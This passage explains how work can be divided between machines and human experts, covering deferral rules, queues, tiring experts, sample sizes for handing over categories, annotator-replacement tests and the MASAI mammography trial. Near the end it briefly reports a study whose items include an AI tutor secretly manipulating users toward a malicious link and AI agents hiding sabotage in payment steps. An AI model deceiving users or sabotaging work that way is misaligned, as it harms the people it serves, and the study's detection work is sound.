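The probabilities also become harder to tell apart as experts are added, because they must add up to 1. Suppose the machine's best answer has a 90 per cent chance of being right and every expert has an 80 per cent chance. With one expert, the ideal outputs are 0.50 for the answer and 0.44 for deferring. With eight identical experts, they are 0.122 for the answer and 0.108 for each expert. The machine should still keep the case, but the gap is about a quarter as large as with one expert, so a smaller training error can reverse the decision.

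For each case, one proposed fix rewards only the correct expert to whom the system already gives the highest score. This removes the extra weight, but training then lowers the scores of the other experts who were right. An expert who starts with a slightly higher score by chance can keep being chosen, while a specialist in rare cases loses out because her score falls too low for her to be assigned any.

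Montreuil and colleagues use one part of their network to estimate the probabilities of the possible answers, which add up to 1, and another to estimate each expert's chance of being right. The experts' chances don't have to add up to 1, so one can rise without lowering the others. The researchers prove a guarantee that doesn't weaken as experts are added, provided the weight on each expert's part of the loss stays fixed. In their comparison, their method was the only one that remained stable as the number of experts grew.

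### Cases that arrive one at a time

An insurer that collects a morning's claims can assign them together. If it has to assign each claim on arrival, it doesn't know whether a later one will need the assessor more. Wu and colleagues handle this by keeping a running count for each decision-maker. The count rises by 1 when the decision-maker receives a case and falls by their target share with every arrival, but never below zero. Each decision-maker's score is their estimated accuracy minus half their count. An assessor with a target of 25 per cent who has just received her first case has a count of 0.75, so her score drops by 37.5 percentage points and then recovers as later cases go to others.

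The system learns each party's accuracy as it assigns cases. In one test, two classifiers trained on medical images from different hospitals shared the images from a third. The error rate was about 23 per cent with equal shares, compared with 16 per cent for a rule that had no limits on the shares and had learned from all the test images in advance. In another test, a human annotator and a neural network shared a set of noisy photographs. The method beat random assignment in every test, though random assignment is easy to beat. In a test on bank customers, collecting 100 cases before assigning them improved the results slightly further but caused a delay.

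These counts keep the shares on target, but they don't represent people waiting for an answer. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include that wait in the cost of deferring. Let $m$ be the chance that the machine's answer is wrong, $c_e$ the cost of an error and $c_r$ the cost of a review. If $b$ cases are already waiting, the system should defer when

$$c_e\,m > c_r + \Delta_t(b),$$

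where $\Delta_t(b)$ is the expected rise in future costs from adding this case to the queue at time $t$. Chow's constant cost of rejection becomes a cost that grows with the queue.

Part of that rise is the case's own wait. If experts finish one case per round with probability $s$, and each waiting case costs $c_w$ per round, then

$$\Delta_t(b) \ge c_w\,\frac{b + 1 - s}{s}.$$

In their main experiment, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and experts finished a case in 35 per cent of rounds. The machine should therefore keep a case if its chance of error is below 31 per cent when the queue is empty, 65 per cent when four cases are waiting, and 91 per cent when seven are waiting. The true thresholds can be higher, because deferring a case also delays those that come after it.

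The system has to learn $m$ from the experts' reviews, and it gets a review only for the cases it defers. If the machine is right on 60 per cent of the answers at some level of confidence, there is a 22 per cent chance that the first three reviewed answers are all correct. A system that treated this observed accuracy as the true accuracy would stop deferring such cases, and so would get no more reviews that could correct the error. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the system act on the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far. Their system therefore defers more at first, unless the queue is long.

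They tested it on simulated streams of 100,000 questions. They measured a language model's confidence as the share of its 20 answers to a question that agreed. On medical exam questions, this was a poor guide to whether the model was right. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the two models in the main tests were right only 79 and 68 per cent of the time. A system that treated confidence as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their method. On mathematics questions, where confidence was more informative, that system did about as well as the basic version of their method.

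### What the queue rule assumes

The model assumes that experts are always right. As with Chow's rule, the comparison should include the expert's chance of error, $h$, which makes the left-hand side $c_e(m - h)$. Suppose the machine has a 40 per cent chance of error, the expert has a 12 per cent chance, the queue is empty and the deferral cost is 0.31. The original rule defers because 0.40 is more than 0.31, but the corrected rule doesn't, because the left-hand side falls to 0.28. Experts' mistakes would also distort what the system learns about the machine, especially if the machine makes the same ones.

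The model also treats arrivals as independent, but a storm can bring a week's flood claims in one morning, and $\Delta_t(b)$ depends on how many more cases will need an expert soon. It gives every review the same chance of being finished in a round, although the cases a machine finds hard may take people longer too, as Saketos and colleagues acknowledge. They also treat the harm from waiting as known. An insurer would have to decide how many days' delay to a claimant is as bad as a wrong refusal, and the rule's thresholds depend directly on the answer. No live experts took part in the tests, so the tests don't show whether people with a long queue would hurry and make more mistakes.

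### Experts who tire

Accuracy can also change over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7 per cent in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. In a set of image labels from crowd workers, Mou and colleagues also found nine workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the two halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks.

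They trained deferral rules for simulated experts whose accuracy followed the record of a real annotator over 50 steps. One version had a separate rule for each step. Another used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. Its input included the result of the expert's last checked answer. The table gives the team's accuracy in per cent.

| Annotator | Rule that ignores time | Separate rule for each step | Recurrent network | Recurrent network without feedback |
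|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| Second | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| Third | 93.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

Most of the gain came from knowing when the expert usually tires. A hospital whose radiologists become less accurate at the same time every day might get much of that gain by changing the deferral threshold on a timetable. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but it added only 0.58 points for the first annotator even when the expert's accuracy suddenly dropped by 15 points.

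The researchers also replayed 200 real answers from each annotator. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance. In a test on chest X-rays, they exaggerated a simulated radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to compare, so the improvement there doesn't indicate what a hospital should expect.

A system that stops deferring to a tired expert also stops receiving evidence about her, so it may not detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring to her occasionally to check. Alves and colleagues propose giving every expert some randomly chosen cases, because sending the hardest cases to the best expert raises her error rate even though her skill hasn't changed. If an assessor moved from category A to category D, her error rate would rise from 4 to 12 per cent, and a manager who looked only at the totals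 might think she had become careless.

Giving experts randomly chosen cases uses up capacity, but the increase in mistakes can be small. If the insurer with time for 250 decisions spent 25 of them on claims drawn at random from all four categories and the rest on D, it would make about two more mistakes per 1,000 claims. It would also keep getting some evidence of how people and the machine perform on the same claims, including in the categories it had handed over to the machine.

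## How much evidence justifies handing over a category?

Checking randomly drawn claims tells an insurer how well people and the machine do in each category, but a small sample can mislead it. In category C of the claims example, people err on 20 per cent of claims and the machine on 10 per cent. Suppose the insurer doesn't know this, and checks $n$ claims decided by people and another $n$ decided by the machine. The standard error of the measured gap, which is roughly how far it tends to fall from the true gap, is

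$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.9}{n}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 50 claims in each set, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points, so the true gap of 10 points is about 1.4 standard errors, and the machine would look no better than people about one time in ten. With 400 claims in each set, the standard error falls to 2.5 points and the gap is 4 standard errors.

The insurer can also work out in advance how many claims to check. Suppose it wants a test that would wrongly favour the machine only 5 per cent of the time if the two were equally good, and that has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap $d$. It then needs about

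$$n = \frac{6.2\,v}{d^2}$$

claims in each set, where $v$ is the variance per claim, 0.25 here. For category C, that is about 155. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. In category B, where people err on 10 per cent of claims and the machine on 6 per cent, the insurer would need about 570 in each set, although only 250 of every 1,000 claims belong to B.

The insurer can usually manage with fewer claims by scoring people and the machine on the same ones. A claim that both get right, or both get wrong, then adds nothing to the gap $d$, so an unusually hard sample doesn't count against only one of them. The variance becomes the share of claims on which exactly one of them is wrong, minus $d^2$. If both are wrong on 8 per cent of the claims in C, only people on 12 per cent and only the machine on 2 per cent, the variance is $0.14 - 0.01 = 0.13$, and about 80 claims are enough. If their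 mistakes were independent, the variance would be 0.25, the same as with separate samples, but the insurer would need reference answers for 155 claims instead of 310. Pairing raises the variance only if people and the machine tend to err on different claims.

### The best-looking of many categories

An insurer that compares many categories and hands over the one with the largest measured gap will usually overestimate its gain. Suppose people and the machine each err on 15 per cent of claims in each of 20 categories. In each category, the insurer checks 50 claims decided by people and 50 decided by the machine. The standard error of each gap is again about 7 points, and the largest of the 20 gaps in the machine's favour will be about 13 points on average. The insurer would expect a large improvement from handing over that category and get none. If it ran a separate 5 per cent test in each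 category, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one test wrongly favoured the machine.

Fresh test data remove this bias. The insurer can use the first samples to choose a category, then measure the gap again on new claims from it. The new estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, because the luck that made the category stand out doesn't carry over. But if the insurer also uses the new claims to make another choice, such as between two machines or two sets of instructions, the bias returns.

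When new claims are scarce, the insurer can demand stronger evidence from the first samples. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 per cent by the number of tests, so with 20 categories, each must pass at 0.25 per cent. The chance of any false approval is then at most 5 per cent. In a category like C, the correction raises the number of claims needed in each separate set from about 155 to about 330. Holm's version is less strict. It tests the category with the strongest evidence at 0.25 per cent, divides the 5 per cent by 19 for the next, and continues until a category fails.

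Small categories may never supply enough claims for any of this. The insurer can merge those that seem alike, at the risk of hiding one in which people do better. It can also keep them separate and pull each measured gap $d_k$ towards the average gap $\bar d$, much as it can combine one assessor's record with her team's:

$$\hat d_k = \bar d + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_k^2}\,(d_k - \bar d),$$

where $s_k$ is the standard error in category $k$ and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true gaps across categories. In the claims example, the machine's true advantage is −4, 4, 10 and −8 points in A to D, so $\bar d$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is about 7. If the insurer measures a gap of 10 points in C from two sets of 50 claims, its best estimate is only about 5. A real insurer has to estimate $\tau$ by checking how much more the measured gaps vary than sampling error would explain. If they don't vary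 more, it has no evidence that the categories differ at all.

### Can the machine replace one annotator?

These calculations need a reference answer for every checked case. Where none exists, an organisation can instead ask whether the machine agrees with its experts as closely as they agree with one another. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) developed a statistical test of this for language models that label texts or images. They require at least three annotators, the people who normally do the labelling, and suggest using 50 to 100 cases.

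The test leaves out one annotator at a time. On each case, it compares how well she and the model agree with the remaining annotators. Let $\rho_f$ be the share of cases on which the model agrees with them at least as well as she does, and $\rho_h$ the share on which she agrees at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats her if the data show, at a chosen level of significance, that

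$$\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon.$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the model being cheaper than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. They repeat the comparison for every annotator and correct for the number of tests, so that on average no more than 5 per cent of the model's wins are false. The model passes if it beats at least half the annotators.

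In an invented example with 100 claims, the model and one assessor agree equally well with her colleagues on 80. The model agrees better on 8 and she agrees better on 12, so $\rho_f$ is 0.88 and $\rho_h$ is 0.92. With a margin of 0.2, the model beats her by 3.6 standard errors. With a margin of 0.1, the result is only 1.3 standard errors, which isn't enough to beat her. A model can therefore pass even if it agrees with the panel slightly less well than the panel's members do. Because the outcome may depend on the margin, an organisation should fix it before seeing the data.

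Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with at least one form of instructions. When the models scored photographs of skin lesions, all of them passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, a difference that an organisation could miss if it tested only the overall score. With a margin of 0.2, the best models usually passed with fewer than 100 cases. With a margin of 0.1, they typically needed 100 to 150, and on three datasets they failed however many cases the researchers used.

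### Does replacing one answer lower agreement?

That test requires the same annotators to label every case, which rarely happens when a large staff shares the work. AltRA-Test, by Omar and colleagues, drops this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of cases with three human answers each, replaces one of the three with the model's answer, and compares agreement before and after. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than a tenth in at least 95 per cent of the samples. For example, if alpha is 0.60 among people, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must stay above 0.56 after the replacement.

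In simulations with known right answers, models that were more accurate than the annotators passed 88 per cent of the time with 100 cases and 98 per cent with 200. Less accurate models passed under 5 per cent of the time.

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 49 of those 71 they raised agreement. Every model passed at judging opinions in restaurant reviews, but none passed at judging persuasiveness. Counting each model's best result from up to five kinds of instructions raised the number of passes to 95, but some of the extra passes may be luck, as can happen when picking the best-looking of many categories.

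One dataset of small photographs had correct answers that didn't depend on the annotators, so the researchers could check whether the models that passed the test were accurate. Nine combinations of model and instructions were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of them passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test becomes meaningless when people hardly agree with each other, because even a model that answers at random can pass. This happened in simulations when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

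### What a replacement test can't detect

Both tests measure whether a machine is interchangeable with a member of the panel, so a machine that shares the panel's mistakes can pass. Calderon and colleagues proved that, for questions with a fixed set of answers, a model gets the highest possible score in their test by always giving the panel's majority answer, even when the majority is wrong.

Suppose three assessors judge 100 claims and all miss the same 10 forged receipts. Each also misjudges 5 claims that the other two get right. A machine that copies the majority gets 10 claims wrong and passes easily. A flawless machine disagrees with the panel on the 10 forgeries, and it agrees with the other two assessors more than the left-out assessor does only on the 5 claims she alone misjudges. With a margin of 0.1, the flawless machine fails, so the insurer would choose the one that misses every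 forgery.

When Omar and colleagues simulated a bias shared by people and the model, less accurate models still passed less than 5 per cent of the time. But they describe shared bias as a limitation of every test that relies on human answers. The choice of panel can also decide the result. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could make a model look good by comparing it with poor annotators, and ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

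Passing the test is also not enough to justify a handover. It shows that the machine can replace one member of a panel, but a handover replaces all of them. Suppose three assessors and a machine each err independently on 10 per cent of claims. The assessors' majority vote is wrong on 2.8 per cent of claims, and this rate would stay the same if the machine replaced any one of them. If it replaced all three, the error rate would rise to 10 per cent.

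### Do experts know something the machine doesn't?

An organisation can also test whether it has a reason to keep its experts. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that takes cases that are identical in the machine's data and checks whether experts can still tell them apart. If they can, they must be using information that the machine doesn't have.

The test puts identical cases into pairs and swaps the experts' two decisions in randomly chosen pairs. If the experts know nothing beyond the recorded data, swapping should add mistakes about as often as it removes them. The researchers repeat the random swaps many times, for example 1,000, and count how often the swapped decisions do at least as well as the real ones. If this almost never happens, luck is a poor explanation for the experts' performance.

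They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. A standard risk score, calculated from nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse, could make the same decision. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 was right for 60 per cent of patients, compared with 55 per cent for the doctors. It also caught 98 per cent of those who needed care, close to the doctors' 99 per cent. On accuracy alone, a hospital might have handed the decision to the score.

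However, among 500 pairs of patients with identical facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made the results worse in 21 pairs and better in only 2. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 1,000 trials. The doctors may have known, for instance, that a patient took blood thinners, which the score doesn't include. An algorithm limited to the nine facts could not have told these patients apart, though one that also received the list of medicines might have. The result holds only if the doctors' decisions didn't cause the outcomes, which is plausible because other specialists usually decided on treatment and the hospital recorded whether discharged patients came back.

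Exact matches are rare in richer data such as X-rays. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that a chosen class of models can't usefully tell apart. A group $S$ qualifies if every model $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\big|\mathrm{Cov}(f(x), y \mid x \in S)\big| \le \alpha,$$

where $y$ is the right answer and $\alpha$ is a small number. Within such a group, a model's predictions have almost no linear relation to the right answers. If the experts' answers do have one, they add information. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill and the models can't tell which, so the best prediction for everyone is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. A doctor who is right about 70 per cent of both the ill and the healthy has a covariance of 0.1 with the right answer. A prediction based on her answers lowers the squared error to 0.21. In general,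 the gain is at least four times the squared covariance, apart from a small allowance for $\alpha$.

They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms that detect a partly or fully collapsed lung. Across all the images, three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. For 148 patients, or 29.6 per cent, every algorithm reported a collapse. The algorithms were therefore wrong about every patient in this group who didn't have one, but the radiologists correctly cleared 42.9, 47.6 and 19.0 per cent of those patients.

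However, the radiologists identified only 84.0, 72.6 and 93.4 per cent of the patients who did have a collapsed lung, compared with 100 per cent for the algorithms. These percentages imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 didn't. The algorithms therefore made 42 mistakes in the group, and the radiologists made 41, 51 and 41. If every mistake counted the same, handing the group to a radiologist would gain almost nothing. Her answer is useful evidence, but to benefit from it the hospital has to combine it with the algorithms' answers or give false alarms more weight than missed cases.

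The reference answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, whose shared mistakes could favour the three being scored. The findings were similar for two of the four other conditions, and the study had too little data to settle the remaining two.

A hospital that finds no evidence that its doctors add information can't conclude that they add none. In the emergency study, only 44 of 1,000 pairs gave any evidence either way, so a smaller hospital could easily have missed the doctors' contribution.

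### Approving a machine only below an error limit

Some organisations only need to know whether the machine's error rate is below a fixed limit, not whether it beats their experts. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and the organisation wants 95 per cent confidence. If the machine's true error rate were 5 per cent, it would get 59 randomly chosen cases right in a row less than 5 per cent of the time. The organisation can therefore approve it after 59 cases without a mistake. With one mistake it needs 93 cases, and with two it needs 124, provided it fixes the number of cases in advance.

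Approval can also apply to only part of the work. Kobayashi, Wakabayashi and Morishima (2021), in *Human+AI Crowd Task Assignment Considering Result Quality Requirements*, assigned labelling tasks to crowd workers and programs. They grouped the tasks that a program had given the same label into clusters. People answered randomly chosen tasks, and the system tested whether their most common answer in a cluster was right often enough. If so, it applied that answer to the rest of the cluster. With a requirement of 90 per cent and a 5 per cent significance level, a cluster with 50 human answers would pass if at least 49 agreed. An insurer could use the same method to hand over the claims that a machine would accept, while people still decide the ones it would refuse.

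According to Kobayashi and colleagues, this method gave the programs many more tasks than methods that wait until a program is good enough for everything. But its guarantee weakens with more tests. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false approval, the guaranteed chance of no false approvals in 20 tests is only 36 per cent. The system also retests after each new human answer, which gives a poor cluster more chances to pass by luck.

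They therefore designed a second method that estimates the combined accuracy of all the approved clusters, including the uncertainty in each. It accepts another cluster only if the combined accuracy is still very likely to meet the requirement, so an accurate cluster can offset an inaccurate one. If accuracy is 98 per cent on 900 tasks and 70 per cent on another 100, the average is 95.2 per cent. That may be acceptable for a set of photographs, but not if the 100 tasks are all the claims from one group of customers. Both methods treat the human answers as correct, so they can't detect human mistakes.

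### When no rule qualifies

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) sets an error limit for a system in which one language model answers a question and another scores the answer and suggests corrections. The first model can revise its answer several times. If an answer reaches the required score within the allowed number of attempts, the system releases it without human review. Otherwise, the system passes the question to an expert. The required score and the number of attempts together make up the release rule.

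To choose a rule, the organisation has experts evaluate a sample of the answers that the candidate rules would release. A binomial test then checks each rule against the error limit, with a weighted Holm correction for testing several rules. The organisation uses the passing rule that releases the most answers. If no rule passes, every question goes to an expert. With a 5 per cent limit and 90 per cent confidence, the chance of choosing a rule that exceeds the limit is at most 10 per cent.

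The researchers tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with three possible scores and up to ten attempts. They repeated the selection 30 times for each number of evaluations. With 1,000 evaluations, the system released 2.5 per cent of answers on average, because no rule qualified in 27 of the 30 repetitions. With 5,000, it released 24.17 per cent. The rule it nearly always chose required a perfect score within ten attempts, and 3 of the 250 answers released under that rule (1.2 per cent) were wrong.

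The strict rule released few answers, so only about 120 of the first 1,000 evaluations would have been relevant to it. With the correction for 30 rules, approval required at least 88 answers with no mistakes or 128 with one, so a single mistake among the 120 was enough to prevent it.

Trusting the second model's scores would have allowed much more automation. Rules that released an answer after several consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 handled 77 to 87 per cent of the questions, but 5.7 to 8.2 per cent of the answers they released were wrong, so every rule exceeded the limit.

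The number of evaluations needed rises steeply as the machine's error rate approaches the limit. In simulations, Cho and Sun needed 600 evaluations when the rate was 5 points below the limit and 16,300 when it was 1 point below. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap, and they proved that no way of choosing which answers to evaluate can avoid this. On a set of 1,676 harder questions, the strict rule was wrong on only 1.48 per cent of the answers it released, but 800 evaluations were never enough to approve it at a 5 per cent limit. At a 10 per cent limit, it qualified in 22 of 30 repetitions.

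These evaluations can take more time than they save. If checking an answer took as long as answering the question, 5,000 evaluations would start saving time overall only after about 20,000 more questions. The guarantee also holds only if neither model changes and later questions resemble the sample. The experiment used benchmark answers and a corrected automatic grader instead of an organisation's own experts, so it doesn't show how disagreement among experts would affect approval.

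An error limit also doesn't account for how well experts do the same work. A 5 per cent limit would keep the machine out of category C, where it would halve the number of mistakes, but would allow a machine that errs on 3 per cent of cases to replace experts who err on 1 per cent. To avoid both outcomes, an organisation has to measure its experts on the same cases and set the limit separately for each category.

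## Does dividing the work beat people or machines alone?

An organisation that has measured its experts and a machine on the same cases can calculate what a division of the work should achieve. The calculation assumes that people will do as well on the cases they keep as they did before. In the claims example, the best split produces 80 mistakes per 1,000 claims, compared with 110 for the machine alone. People make 40 of those mistakes on the 500 claims they keep. If their error rate on these claims rose from 8 to 14 per cent, the split would do no better than the machine alone.

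### What different studies can show

Many studies of divided work only simulate the division. The researchers collect answers from people and a machine separately, then calculate how often the team would have been right under some rule, as Raghu and colleagues did with retinal photographs. This allows them to try hundreds of rules on the same answers, but nobody works through just the cases that a rule would have assigned to them.

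In an experiment with live participants, people receive only their share of the cases, so the results include any effect of seeing fewer or harder cases. However, the participants are often online workers doing an unfamiliar task for an hour. A field trial tests the divided system in ordinary use. If researchers randomly assign cases to the new system or the old one, they can measure what matters in practice, such as how many cancers a screening programme misses. But a trial usually tests a single arrangement with several new features, so it can't show which of them made the difference.

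Studies also differ in whether they divide the work. In many experiments, the machine only gives advice and a person decides every case. These experiments provide little evidence about what would happen if the machine decided some cases alone.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the machine alone and the two together. The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A negative value means the combination did worse.

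| Comparison | Average $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better party alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the machine was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
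| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, for work divided in advance | 0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

On average, people did better with a machine's help than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. This shortfall came from cases where the machine was better than people. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both.

In one of the experiments, the machine was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People spotted fake reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the machine, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. At identifying birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

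In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to people and machines in advance. Their average result was positive, but the confidence interval ran from a substantial loss to a large gain. The meta-analysis therefore provides almost no evidence about divided work, though it is good evidence that joint decisions often lose some of the machine's accuracy.

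Even for joint decisions, the average result is a poor predictor of how any particular system will perform, because nearly 98 per cent of the variation in results came from real differences between studies and systems rather than sampling error. The experiments also predate current language models.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and suggests one possible source of that variation. Most of the studies lacked features that would help participants learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. Combinations did somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback. Explanations of the machine's answers were associated with gains when participants also got feedback and with losses when they didn't. But the studies differed in other ways too, so the reanalysis can't show that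 feedback caused the improvement.

A 2025 working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the best policy lets the machine decide the cases on which it is confident and gives people the uncertain ones (summarised in Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*). Once the work was divided this way, showing people the machine's predictions added little. People gave the predictions too little weight and put in less effort when the machine seemed confident.

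### Different mistakes that confidence doesn't reveal

Assigning questions by confidence gave Xu and colleagues about four more correct answers on 952 test questions than the model alone, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. That gain is far too small to rule out chance, and perfect assignment would have gained about 20 times as much. The questions came from eight sets, on which online workers' majority answers were 19 percentage points less accurate than those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

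The potential gain was larger on the questions where the model was least confident. On 122 such questions, the model scored 37.7 per cent and people scored 35.2. A rule that chose people when the model's confidence was low and no higher than theirs scored 41.8. A perfect assigner would have scored 53.3, so the rule achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over the model alone. This gain was also too small to be statistically significant.

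People and the model made recognisably different mistakes on three of the sets:

- On questions that required a web search, the 12 that only people got right could all be answered by looking up a single fact. The model was better at questions that required several linked searches.
- In conversations with an AI tutor that might have a hidden aim, people noticed attempts at social manipulation, such as steering the user towards providing a researcher's email address. The model noticed technical threats, such as suspicious links.
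- In records of AI agents doing office work, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud. The model caught sabotage hidden in routine steps, such as a wrong amount in a payment.

Dividing the work by confidence could not take advantage of the differences in the last two sets. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was about as likely to be higher for a wrong answer as for a right one, so recalibrating it wouldn't help.

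Assigning whole sets would hardly have helped either. People beat the model on only one of the eight sets, the tutor conversations, where they got 50 of 60 questions right and the model got 49. Giving people that set and the model the rest would gain one question in 952. A useful category would have to be narrower, such as conversations involving social manipulation. But the researchers found such categories by reading questions after they knew who had answered correctly, so the categories need testing on new questions. People also got 12 simple searches right that the model got wrong, but this isn't enough to justify giving them all the simple searches, because the model may have got many more right that people got wrong.

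Xu and colleagues also tried dividing each question into parts. The model broke a question into about nine parts on average, answered those it was confident about, passed the other fifth to people, and then combined all the answers. Among the 122 low-confidence questions, this worked well on the 20 that required web searches, scoring 55 per cent, compared with 45 for people alone and 30 for the model alone. Each search could be done separately, and people could supply the facts that the model was unsure of.

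However, the divided system got all 17 deception questions wrong. In one conversation, a tutor secretly tried to get the user to click on a malicious link. The model divided this case into ten questions about gardening, the conversation's apparent topic, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Across all 122 questions, the method scored 29.5 per cent, lower than either people or the model alone.

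The study used only one model. Experts might also have answered many more of the science questions correctly than the online workers did, which would increase the potential gain from dividing the work.

### Learning how many decisions to leave to people

In some tasks, one decision limits the others. If a clinic gives the last morning appointment to one patient, another has to come in the afternoon. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) studies how to divide such tasks using a system called CoMatch. CoMatch assigns some patients to appointments, choosing the set of matches with the highest total predicted chance of attendance, and leaves the other $b$ patients to a person.

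The system learns the best value of $b$ by trial and error. For each round, it picks the value with the highest

$$\bar u_b + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log T}{n_b}},$$

where $\bar u_b$ is the average result so far when people had $b$ patients, $n_b$ is the number of times the system has tried that value, and $T$ is the total number of rounds. The second term favours values it has seldom tried, so that a few unlucky results don't rule out a good one. As the evidence for a value accumulates, the term shrinks and the average result matters more.

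The algorithm makes every decision when $b = 0$, and the person makes every decision when $b$ equals the number of patients. The best value of $b$ therefore does at least as well on average as either party alone. This guarantee doesn't cover the learning period, when the system has to try worse values to find the best one.

The researchers tested the system with 800 online participants, who completed 6,400 tasks for a fictional hospital. Each task had 20 patients and ten time slots with two places each. The algorithm placed up to 15 patients, then the participant had two minutes to place the rest. As in the radar study by Kaza and colleagues, people did the work the system left them, so the results include the effect of their workload.

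On average, results were best when people made 18 of the 20 decisions and the algorithm made the other two, better than when either made all 20. The researchers deliberately gave people more accurate information about attendance than they gave the algorithm, so people's large share isn't surprising. The best number of decisions for people to make was 20 for the top 40 per cent of participants, who did better without the algorithm, 15 for the middle fifth and 18 for the bottom 40 per cent. The low performers did poorly with any large number of patients, so their figure isn't a reason to give them more work than the middle group.

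The time limit may explain part of the gain from automating two decisions. Participants had two minutes regardless of how many patients they received, so they had 6 seconds per patient with 20 patients and 6.7 with 18. If they ran out of time, the researchers filled the remaining places at random. With a longer limit, people might have managed all 20 at least as well.

The researchers also ran the learning after the experiment, on the recorded results, with 2,000 rounds in each main run. A clinic that handled 20 patients per round would need 40,000 patients to complete that many rounds, and the best value could change in the meantime if staff left or became more experienced.

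### Breast-cancer screening

Breast-cancer screening provides much stronger evidence, because a large trial tested a new way of allocating radiologists' time in ordinary practice. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which a machine first scored the images for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read images scored 1 to 9, and two read images scored 10.

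Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's detection and workload results in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026.

| | Readers chosen by risk score | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
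| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With the machine, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers. But finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening but before the next one is due, is a better measure of whether the new procedure misses dangerous disease. The trial was designed to show that this rate would be no more than 20 per cent higher with the machine. It was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The new procedure therefore met that target, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

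The group screened with the machine had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. A later screening would probably have found many of the extra cancers, and some might never have caused symptoms. The trial can't yet show how many women benefited from an earlier diagnosis.

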